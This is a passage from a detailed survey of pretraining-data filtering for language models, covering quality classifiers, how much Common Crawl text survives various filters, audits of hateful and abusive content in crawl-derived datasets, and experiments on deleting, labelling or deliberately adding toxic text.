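Subject and style affected the score more than location did. Among opinion articles, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, after the researchers accounted for length and style. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. A student who writes about a family meal in the first person is therefore at a disadvantage regardless of how well the student writes.

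The filter was also a poor measure of other kinds of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. For English proficiency essays, the exam question predicted the filter's score far better than human examiners' marks did.

The schools in these tests were not a random sample, since all of them used the same website template, and student journalism makes up a tiny part of the web. But the news result matters for harmful text in general, because a false article in a professional style can look just like the sources the classifier learned from.

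### How much text is left

Developers measure these steps on different crawls, in different orders and in different units, which makes them hard to compare. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several common filters to the same random sample of about 670 million tokens. They did so to find out whether large models need such filters at all, and theirs eventually did better without them. Their retention rates are also useful in themselves. Out of every 1,000 tokens in the sample, these were left:

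| Filter | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 |
| English filter alone | 282 |
| Repetition rule alone | 453 |
| Stop-word rule alone | 504 |
| All the RefinedWeb rules together | 130 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 21 |

DCLM-Baseline is a widely used dataset whose developers applied rules like RefinedWeb's, removed duplicates and then chose pages with a fastText classifier.

If the English, repetition and stop-word filters worked independently, together they would leave 0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504 of the text, or about 64 tokens in 1,000. The full set of RefinedWeb rules includes these three and several more, yet it leaves 130, so the filters must remove much of the same text. For example, a page of Russian spam could fail all three.

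Removing duplicates and selecting pages with the classifier then cut the 130 tokens to 21. These steps remove more of the text that already looks like ordinary English than any other part of the process, keeping only about one token in six. For the full dataset, Mohri and colleagues put the remaining share at about 1% of Common Crawl, compared with 2.1% in their sample. One likely reason for the difference is that a small random sample less often includes both a page and its copies, so deduplication removes less of it.

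The rates also depend on whether developers count tokens or documents. The English filter left 28% of tokens here, but Penedo and colleagues had 48% of their documents left after filtering by web address and language. Tokenizers designed mainly for English tend to split other languages into more tokens per word, so filtering out those languages removes a larger share of tokens than of documents.

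Order makes an even bigger difference to how much each step seems to remove. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models, reports that simple rules removed 76% of the pool and the English filter only another 2.5%. The English filter's threshold of 0.65 was not especially lenient, but the developers ran it last because it was the slowest step, and by then the other rules had removed most of the pages it would have caught. The order does not change which pages survive these filters, because each one tests a page separately. It can change which pages survive the removal of duplicates, because whether a page is a duplicate depends on which others are still there.

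### What harmful text remains

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) examined the crawl from November and December 2020, which contained 2.6 billion pages. They took a random 1% of its files, kept about 5.8 million pages after filtering by language, and searched these for hate speech with three detectors. One flagged 4.02% of pages and another 5.24%. The third counted words and phrases from a list of hateful terms. It flagged 6.38% of pages with a threshold of three matches and 17.78% with a threshold of one.

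The three main figures are close, but the detectors often flagged different pages. The word list picked up racial slurs, one of the other detectors also flagged debates about racial supremacy, and the third flagged many pornographic pages describing violence against particular ethnic groups. Two of the detectors were trained on text from social media and web forums, and the study does not measure how often they are wrong on ordinary web pages. If 1% of pages were hateful, a detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest would flag about 5% of pages. The figures therefore show that Common Crawl contains a lot of text that resembles hate speech, but they are weak evidence of exactly how much of it is hateful.

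For sexual content, Luccioni and Viviano used only a word list. It matched at least once on 2.36% of pages and at least ten times on 0.73%.

They also tested whether quality filtering would remove this material. They calculated each page's perplexity, which measures how badly a small language model trained on good text, usually Wikipedia, predicts the page. A low perplexity means the page resembles that text. They then split the pages into three equal groups by perplexity and compared the lowest group with the highest.

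| Share of pages flagged | Best third | Worst third |
|---|---|---|
| Ten or more sexual terms | 0.08% | 1.98% |
| Hate speech, first detector | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| Hate speech, second detector | 5.77% | 5.66% |

Choosing pages that resemble Wikipedia would remove nearly all of the most sexually explicit pages. It would do little about hate speech, and the second detector found slightly more of it in the third of pages most like Wikipedia. Pornographic pages often consist of keywords and short captions, which don't resemble an encyclopedia article, but a hateful essay can be written in complete sentences.

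Later audits examined datasets from LAION, a German nonprofit that collected image links and their captions from Common Crawl. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane et al., 2023) compared the captions in a dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs with those in one of about two billion, and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. The comparison covers only two datasets, so it does not establish that a larger crawl always has a higher rate of hateful content.

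David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for illegal images in the still larger LAION-5B, which contained more than five billion pairs. In December 2023 he reported 3,226 entries suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. It could not remove the links from copies that people had already downloaded, or change the models they had trained.

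Child-protection organisations keep digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so a program can recognise many of them without anyone viewing them. No similar register exists for most harmful text, and changing a few words is enough to avoid an exact match. Developers who want to remove such text therefore usually need a classifier, which will make some errors.

### Building a corpus in 2026

Marin, a project at Open Athena that develops its models in public, is a well-documented example of building on datasets that others have already cleaned. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters. The team began training it in August 2026 and planned to use 18 trillion tokens over about three months.

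*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin's team started with 152 open datasets containing 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the text came from a few large datasets that other developers had built using Common Crawl and similar archives. Marin's corpus therefore also reflects those developers' choices about extraction and filtering.

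The team removed duplicates across all the datasets together, which took out 2.13 trillion tokens, or about 8%. This is far less than the half that Penedo and colleagues removed from Common Crawl, probably because many of the datasets had already been through a similar step. The team then removed any document that shared 13 consecutive words with the questions or answers in the tests it would use to evaluate the model, which took out another 13.66 billion tokens. OpenAI had tried something similar for GPT-3, but a bug made it miss some overlaps, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

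The Marin team handles quality differently from GPT-3's developers. A classifier places each document in one of five quality bands, with separate standards for different kinds of content, such as code and prose. Another program sorts the documents into 40 topics. The team then chooses how often to sample from each of the 200 combinations of quality band and topic, so it can repeat some documents and use others rarely. Held writes that relatively poor text can still be useful, because much of the text a model encounters in use is messy.

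To choose the 200 weights, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and measured how each did on benchmarks. The team then fitted a statistical model to the results to predict which mixture would do best. OpenAI had set GPT-3's sampling weights based on which sources it considered better. Marin's method replaces much of that judgement with measurement, but the weights can only reflect what the benchmarks test. If a topic contains a lot of hateful text and also helps with the benchmarks, this calculation alone gives no reason to use less of it.

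Some researchers are replacing both the extractor and the filters with a language model. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) describes giving a model a page's raw HTML and a written description of useful training data. The model either turns the page into clean text or discards it. This approach produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the DCLM method from the same pool of Common Crawl pages. Models trained on the result also predicted text better than models trained on DCLM's data.

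Running a large model over the whole web would cost too much, so the project trained three much smaller models to imitate it. They agreed with the large model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page, which would mean 54 million disagreements in every billion pages. The project used the small models to build a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. Since the instructions are in ordinary language, a developer could add a description of harmful text to them, but would then have to retrain the small models to follow it.

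## Whether quality filters still help when computing power grows

Strict quality filters don't leave much text. DCLM-Baseline, a dataset made from about 1% of Common Crawl, has 3.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per model parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore need 20 trillion tokens, or about five passes through DCLM-Baseline. A developer could instead loosen the filters and train on more of the crawl.

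Whether quality filtering produces a better model seems to depend on how much computing power the developer has. With enough computing power, training without a quality filter may work best, but current training runs are probably thousands of times too small for that.

### Early evidence against strict filters

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) tested the GPT-3 filtering rule at six levels of strictness. The loosest discarded 41% of documents and the strictest about 93%. Gao used more raw text for the stricter settings so that every training set came to 40 gigabytes, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. Average accuracy across 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter got stricter. On almost every task, at least one looser setting beat the strictest one.

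Since the training sets were all the same size, a shortage of text can't explain the fall. Gao attributes it to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once people select hard on it. The classifier had learned to recognise pages like those Reddit users linked to, which is only a rough stand-in for good writing. To check this, Gao measured how much of each training set resembled books. If the filter favoured good writing in general, that share should have risen. It stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply.

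In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found that a strict filter can hurt performance when a model trains for longer. They worked with models that match images to captions, starting from 128 million image-caption pairs and a filter that kept the best 10%. When they trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5%. Beyond about 450 million examples, the model trained without the filter did better. By then the filtered model had seen each pair about 35 times, and the unfiltered model fewer than four times.

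They modelled this by assuming that the value of an example decays each time the model sees it again:

value after k repeats = initial value × (1/2)^(k/τ)

τ is the number of repeats it takes to halve the data's value. In their data, a fourth pass over the best tenth of the pairs was worth less than a first pass over the third-best tenth. The best threshold therefore loosened as training got longer. Under their formula, the best choice for a standard image test was to keep the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

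Both studies are small by current standards, and neither showed that a language model could do best with no quality filter at all.

### Training on the unfiltered crawl

Mohri and colleagues tested which dataset would give the best language model if computing power were unlimited. They could not feasibly train on their full pool of 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from before 2023, so they took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and filtered those. This kept the filtered and unfiltered versions in proportion. Their models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters.

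On the smallest sample, the researchers compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. Three used a single filter each: English only, the repetition rule or the stop-word rule. The fourth applied all the RefinedWeb rules, and the fifth was DCLM-Baseline. For each version, they varied model size and training length, repeating the text many times if necessary, to find the best result it could give.

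Their main measure was loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. A model that guessed at random would have scored about 10.8. Their best model on the smallest sample scored 3.37, which corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between about 29 equally likely tokens. They measured loss on C4, a collection of educational web pages and a set of artificially generated texts. These are much closer to what quality filters keep than to what they discard, so any bias in the test probably favoured the filters.

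The smallest model did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the four versions with looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes over the sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on all five filtered versions, and larger models needed less training to do so. The best result came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

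The DCLM-Baseline version had only 14 million tokens (2.1% of 670 million), which may have put it at a disadvantage. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version contained, and training on the unfiltered text still gave better results once the models were large enough.

### Adding junk on purpose

Ordinary web pages that fail a quality filter may still contain something useful, so Mohri and colleagues tested how much real junk a model could tolerate by adding two kinds to the sample. The first was a random sequence of words from a set of 10,000, each made up of random letters. The second was extra Common Crawl pages with the words in each page shuffled. At most, they added eight times as much shuffled text as original text.

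Both kinds of junk hurt the smallest model, but the harm shrank as the models grew. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with shuffled text than without it, except at the eightfold level, where the model was still improving when training stopped. Shuffling keeps the same words on each page, so a model that often sees "France" and "Paris" together can learn that they are related even when the sentences make no sense.

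Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. Suppose the training data is a mixture of tasks, some useful and some junk, and the inputs for each task are distinct enough to tell apart. The model is a matrix that turns inputs into predictions. Its rank, r, is the number of separate patterns it can hold. Each pattern has a strength σ, which is greater if the task is common. With the patterns ordered from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

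error = noise + σ² of pattern r + 1 + σ² of pattern r + 2 + …

A model of rank r learns the r strongest patterns and misses the rest. For example, a mixture might have useful patterns of strength 4 and 2 and a junk pattern of strength 3. A model of rank 2 learns the patterns of strength 4 and 3, so the junk takes the place of the useful pattern of strength 2 and adds 2² = 4 to the error. A model of rank 3 learns all three patterns, so it misses nothing useful.

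The formula explains why large models tolerate junk, but not why they benefit from it. Under the formula, a model with enough rank does equally well on the useful tasks with or without the junk. The improvement in the experiments probably comes from real information in the discarded pages, or from the extra text making it harder for the model to memorise the rest.

### Text that is false

The matrix model also assumes that junk looks different from good text. At the start of a document, a language model has no earlier words to indicate whether the text is shuffled. When Mohri and colleagues measured loss on only the first token, the advantage from adding shuffled text disappeared. This hardly matters in practice, because people rarely use a model to generate a single token with nothing before it.

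False statements are a more serious exception. A page that says Copenhagen is the capital of France can look just like a correct one, and a model trained on enough of these false pages will probably learn the wrong capital. More parameters would not help it tell which page is correct.

Whether a filter helps then depends on whether it can tell true text from false. Say that a share p of the relevant training text gives the right answer, and that a filter keeps a fraction R of the right text and W of the wrong text. A simplified version of the paper's theory gives

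share that is right after filtering = pR / (pR + (1 − p)W)

If half of the text is accurate, a filter that keeps 80% of the accurate text and 20% of the inaccurate text raises the accurate share from 50% to 80%. If 95% is already accurate, the same filter raises the share only to about 99%. A filter that keeps equal fractions of both leaves the share unchanged. Ordinary quality filters may come close to this, at least for news. Gururangan and colleagues built a replica of GPT-3's filter, and it scored reliable and unreliable outlets about the same.

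Mohri and colleagues argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. They took exam questions in four subjects, found pages containing the same keywords, and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most pages did neither. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics the averages were 2.80 and 0.23, and in world religions they found no contradicting pages.

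This is reassuring about textbook facts, but the check does not cover subjects like vaccines or elections. False pages may be far more common there than in astronomy, where few people have a reason to publish false claims.

### How much computing power it would take

The unfiltered text produced the better model on a small sample, where the filtered versions soon ran out of new material. A developer with the whole crawl can train for much longer before running out of new filtered text. To estimate when the unfiltered crawl would produce the better model at full scale, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples, using only the RefinedWeb rules as the filter.

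Researchers count training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The usual approximation, which *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also uses, is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The table applies this formula to the results for the one-billion-parameter model.

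| Size of sample | Passes before unfiltered text wins | Tokens processed | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 0.67 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

A sample 15 times as large took about 150 times as much compute. Larger models needed fewer passes over the data. A model with 80 million parameters never caught up on the largest sample.

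Mohri and colleagues made two estimates by extending the trend to the full 240 trillion tokens. They assumed 600 training tokens per parameter for one, following the model DeepSeek V4, and four passes over the pool for the other, because earlier research had found diminishing returns from further passes. The crossover was near 10³⁰ FLOP in both estimates.

The two methods give the same compute figure but imply very different models. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for about 42 passes through the pool. With only four passes, the model would have about 174 trillion parameters, roughly 1,000 times as many as GPT-3.

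The estimate is also a long extrapolation. The full pool is 24,000 times as large as the biggest sample, and each trend line has only one point per model size. The points fit the lines very closely, but there are too few to show whether the trend bends at larger scales. The researchers also did not extrapolate for looser filters. A filter that keeps all the English text, for example, might still beat the raw crawl well past 10³⁰ FLOP.

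### Where current models stand

Mohri and colleagues put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure they take from xAI's documentation for Grok 4. The crossover would need 2,000 times as much, or about 10³⁰ FLOP. They call this "far from an outlandish amount" of compute for the near future and cite a forecast of runs of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which is a tenth of what the crossover would need.

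Some leading models are trained with much less computing power than the estimated crossover. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the crossover. Kaplan credits rapid improvements in algorithms. He also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure.

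If Kaplan is right, developers could keep improving their models for years without coming near 10³⁰ FLOP. Better algorithms might also move the crossover, though the direction is hard to predict. A method that got more out of repeated text would help strict filters, and one that got more out of messy text would help the unfiltered crawl.

For now, quality filtering still helps, most clearly for small developers. *From Data to Device* describes versions of a German model with 2.7 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens using about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The mildest setting of the team's educational-quality filter made no difference to German benchmark scores, but a stricter one improved them measurably.

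### Between strict filtering and none

Developers can also loosen their filters instead of removing them, and some newer results support this. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*. This design has become dominant because it saves computing power, but Mohri and colleagues tested only dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token.

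Jha and colleagues found that repeated text harms mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. With 80 million active parameters, a dense model could train on the same data about eight times with little harm, while mixture-of-experts models began to get worse at four. In one comparison, training once on unfiltered Common Crawl text produced a better model than training on filtered DCLM-Baseline text repeated 32 times. They expect a filter of medium strictness to beat both.

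It is not clear how this changes the estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP. Strict filters force more repetition, which should hurt a mixture-of-experts model more and make the crossover happen with less compute. But in the larger samples, the unfiltered text also needed several passes before it outperformed the filtered text, and those passes would hurt such a model more too. Jha and colleagues reduced the damage with dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, so a developer might be able to keep a strict filter for longer as compute grows.

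More computing power does not seem to make repetition much more useful. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of times to repeat high-quality text depends only mildly on the size of the model. A developer with more computing power will eventually need different text.

Some useful training data may come from pages that current filters reject for poor reasons. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) argues that a single quality score is too crude, because different pages help with different skills. Its filters sort pages by several properties, including timeliness. Pages with middling quality scores, selected by timeliness alone, were better training data for reasoning and coding than the top-scoring pages as a whole. Selecting by combinations of properties improved coding results by up to 13.7% over the top-scoring pages. These results fit Gao's explanation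 that strict filters do badly because they measure quality badly. If that is correct, a better measure should help.

### What loss does not measure

Mohri and colleagues studied only pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities were 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital. A small advantage in loss from unfiltered text might therefore make little difference to the finished model, or it might grow during post-training, and the experiments cannot rule out either possibility.

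They also did not test for harmful behaviour. Their models may have become more likely to produce racist abuse or repeat someone's home address as they trained on more of the raw crawl, and the loss figures would not necessarily show it. C4, one of the three test sets, had already been filtered with an obscenity blocklist. Measuring how toxic training text affects behaviour would require separate experiments.

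The argument for dropping quality filters is much weaker when applied to harm filters, because it depends on how much text a filter removes. The RefinedWeb rules removed 87% of the tokens in the sample. A filter that removed the most dangerous 1% would leave almost as much to train on as no filter at all, although the model would lose whatever that 1% could teach it. A developer with 10³⁰ FLOP available could stop filtering for quality and still filter for harm. The harm filter would then also have to catch the pornographic pages that quality filters now remove as a side effect.

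## Removing toxic text before training

A developer who finds toxic pages in a training corpus can delete them, keep them with a label, or rewrite them. In early experiments, deletion made models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognising it and at handling the language of minorities. In newer experiments, all with small models, labelling and rewriting mostly did better than deletion.

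Most of these studies measure toxicity with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments. It defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Instructions for making a nerve agent would not count if they were politely worded, so developers who want to remove weapons knowledge need other filters.

Few early developers filtered for toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 well-known models, from BERT in 2018 to LLaMA in 2023. The developers of all 17 filtered the training data for quality, but only those of T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM also filtered it for toxicity.

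### Deleting pages that contain listed words

Google trained T5 on C4, a dataset filtered for toxic text with a public blocklist called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list began as a way to stop a search engine from suggesting these words as people typed, and it includes "sex". A blocklist takes little compute to run, and anyone can read it to work out why a page is missing.

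*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compares C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long on average as the ones that stayed. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word, whatever its subject.

The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Among the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Bender, Gebru and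 colleagues had warned of this effect in the same year.

The researchers also estimated the dialect of each page, using a model that had learned from tweets and US census data.

| Dialect of English | Pages the blocklist removed | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

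One likely reason for the gap is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers use inoffensively among themselves. The blocklist explains only part of the scarcity of African American English in the last column, since the dialect would still have made up only about 0.11% of the pages without it. The rest must come from the crawl, C4's other filters or the dialect model, which may miss the dialect in text that doesn't look like a tweet.

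A blocklist also misses hateful text that contains none of the listed words, such as an insinuation about an ethnic group. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* recommends against using blocklists to build corpora from the web.

### Deleting pages by classifier score

A classifier can take context into account, so it could in principle keep a medical page and remove an abusive one that uses the same words. One reason to run it before pretraining is that later training may not remove what a model has learned from toxic text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further training on non-toxic text made models less likely to produce toxic text spontaneously, but that they could still do so when a prompt led them towards it.

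*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of filter at DeepMind. The researchers scored C4's documents with Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. For each of three thresholds, they removed the documents that scored above it and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. They gave each model the openings of sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of 100,000 web excerpts, and generated 25 continuations of each opening. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5.

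| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic opening | Non-toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

The filter reduced toxic output, but it also removed a large amount of text. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, meaning they were more likely toxic than not, because C4 had already been filtered with a blocklist. So even the loosest threshold removed about 25 documents for every one that scored that high, and the strictest removed about 130. The model trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. When tested on guessing the last word of a passage, the strictly filtered model was right 34.9% of the time, compared with 50.1% for the model trained without this filter.

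Welbl and colleagues also tried filtering outputs. They had the model write up to four continuations, stopping at the first one that a separate classifier accepted. This cut the two figures to 31% and 5% without any extra filtering of the training data, a better result than the strictest training filter achieved. Combining the methods cut them to 8% and 1%.

Human raters agreed that the filters had reduced toxicity, but after strong filtering they judged most of the continuations that Perspective API scored very high to be non-toxic. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". If a developer kept tightening the filter to lower the score, the model might mostly learn not to mention gay people.

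### Who loses from a biased filter

Before the extra filtering, the DeepMind model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well. Filtering made it worse at both, but more so for women. Among ethnic groups, its predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. The model was already much worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened that gap.

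*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same kind of bias in methods that developers apply after pretraining, and stronger detoxification increased the bias. The bias comes from the labelled data used to train toxicity classifiers. African American English and the names of minority groups occur unusually often in text labelled toxic, so a classifier learns to treat them as signs of toxicity.

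Output filters can appear fairer than they are when researchers compare methods by loss. Welbl and colleagues showed that if every possible response has at least a chance ε of passing an output filter, then

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

where n is the number of tokens. Suppose a filter lets through only 1% of responses about female actors. On a 100-token passage about one of them, the loss would rise by at most 0.046 per token, from a starting point of about 3.4. Users would almost never see such a passage, and the loss would hardly show it.

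OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes correcting some of this bias in an image generator. The company trained classifiers to remove sexual and violent images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set the thresholds to catch as many as possible, reasoning that it could add data later but could not easily remove what a model had already learned. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. They also cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. When OpenAI entered the prompt "a ceo" into a test model trained on filtered data, it produced almost only images of men, a stronger bias than in the same model trained on unfiltered data.

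To correct this, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and gave each remaining image a weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts four times as much in training. Weighting brought the frequencies of both words to within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company made the filters less selective for the next version, which added training data and reduced the bias against images of women.

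The developer of a text model could try the same correction. C4's blocklist kept 58% of the pages in African American English and about 94% of those in White-aligned English, so counting each surviving African American English page about 1.6 times would restore the original ratio. This would not bring back the pages containing the reclaimed slur, because the blocklist removed all of them.

### Producing toxic text and recognising it

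Some tasks, such as helping to moderate a forum, require a model to understand toxic text. To find out how filtering affects this ability, Longpre and colleagues filtered a version of C4 that had not been through the blocklist. This was part of a study in which they trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and varied the age, filtering or sources of the training data.

Models trained on data filtered more strictly for toxicity produced less toxic text but were worse at identifying it, even after fine-tuning (further training) on that task. The models that identified it best were trained on data put through an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

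Filtering also affected performance on questions unrelated to toxicity. The strictest filter kept 61% of the documents and lowered scores on a broad set of question-answering tests by 2.7% on average. The loosest kept 98% and made almost no difference. Part of the loss may come from having less text. But the inverse filter removed 8% of the documents and raised the scores by 1.7%, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

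Filtering out low-quality pages made models better at answering questions and at identifying toxicity, but also made them produce more toxic text. The quality classifier scored the most toxic documents in the corpora higher, on average, than the least toxic ones. Books, for example, contain well-edited sentences along with swearing and sex. When Longpre and colleagues removed the books from The Pile, another corpus they tested, toxic output fell by about 6% and question-answering scores fell by 2.7%. Removing the much smaller social media sources changed toxic output by less than 1%.

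These are early results from small models. They are weak evidence of how a finished chatbot would behave, because neither Longpre's team nor Welbl's trained its models to refuse harmful requests.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

If training on toxic text teaches a model to recognise toxicity, a developer might use that ability to suppress toxic output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. They trained versions of it on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data.

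Before detoxification, the models trained on more 4chan text were generally more toxic. The researchers tried to detoxify them with a prompt asking for respectful language, with steering, and with two kinds of post-training. Steering finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. The post-training methods were supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups.

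| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data was worse than the other model before treatment but better after every treatment, though supervised fine-tuning made little difference to either. With steering, the benefit peaked at 10% and then shrank.

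The explanation Li and colleagues offer concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If the direction for toxicity lay close to the one for informal speech, steering away from toxicity would also make the model stiff. In tiny artificial models, rare concepts were highly entangled and became less so as the researchers added examples of them.

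The evidence for this in Olmo-1B is weaker. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected toxicity only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. But accuracy rose by more than that in a few parts of the model, and steering acts only on the 30 parts where accuracy is highest.

Strong steering also damaged the 4chan-trained model's ordinary writing. It raised the model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, a much bigger increase than in the clean model. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65. On ToxiGen, the weakly steered 4chan-trained model was less toxic than even the strongly steered clean model, but on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* it was not.

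This experiment doesn't justify leaving a crawl as it is. The best model's training data was 10% 4chan, while only 0.6% of the documents in C4 and 4.3% of those in GPT-2's training data were likely to be toxic. The benefit also depends on later steering. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model trained this way and ran it without steering would get a more toxic model than if the developer had left 4chan out.

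### Labelling toxic text

Baack suggested marking toxic passages in the training data instead of deleting them. Korbak, Shi and colleagues had already tried something similar in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). Earlier researchers had used markers to control a model's style, but this study established the approach of marking text as good or bad throughout pretraining.

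The method has three steps:

1. A classifier scores each sentence in the training data for toxicity.
2. A program puts a marker before the sentence, meaning "good" if the score is acceptable and "bad" if it is not.
3. The model learns to predict the markers and sentences together. When someone uses it, the software starts the text with the "good" marker.

Ordinary pretraining maximises the log probability of the text, log P(text). When the developer puts a marker before each sentence, training instead maximises log P(marker 1, sentence 1, marker 2, sentence 2, …). The model still learns from toxic sentences, but it learns to expect them only after a "bad" marker.

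Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from The Pile. The average toxicity score of the models' text was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with markers. Deleting toxic documents also worked well, but it lowered accuracy on a reading test, while the model trained with markers did slightly better than the ordinary one. Models trained with markers for only the last half or the last tenth of training produced more toxic text than the one trained with them from the start.

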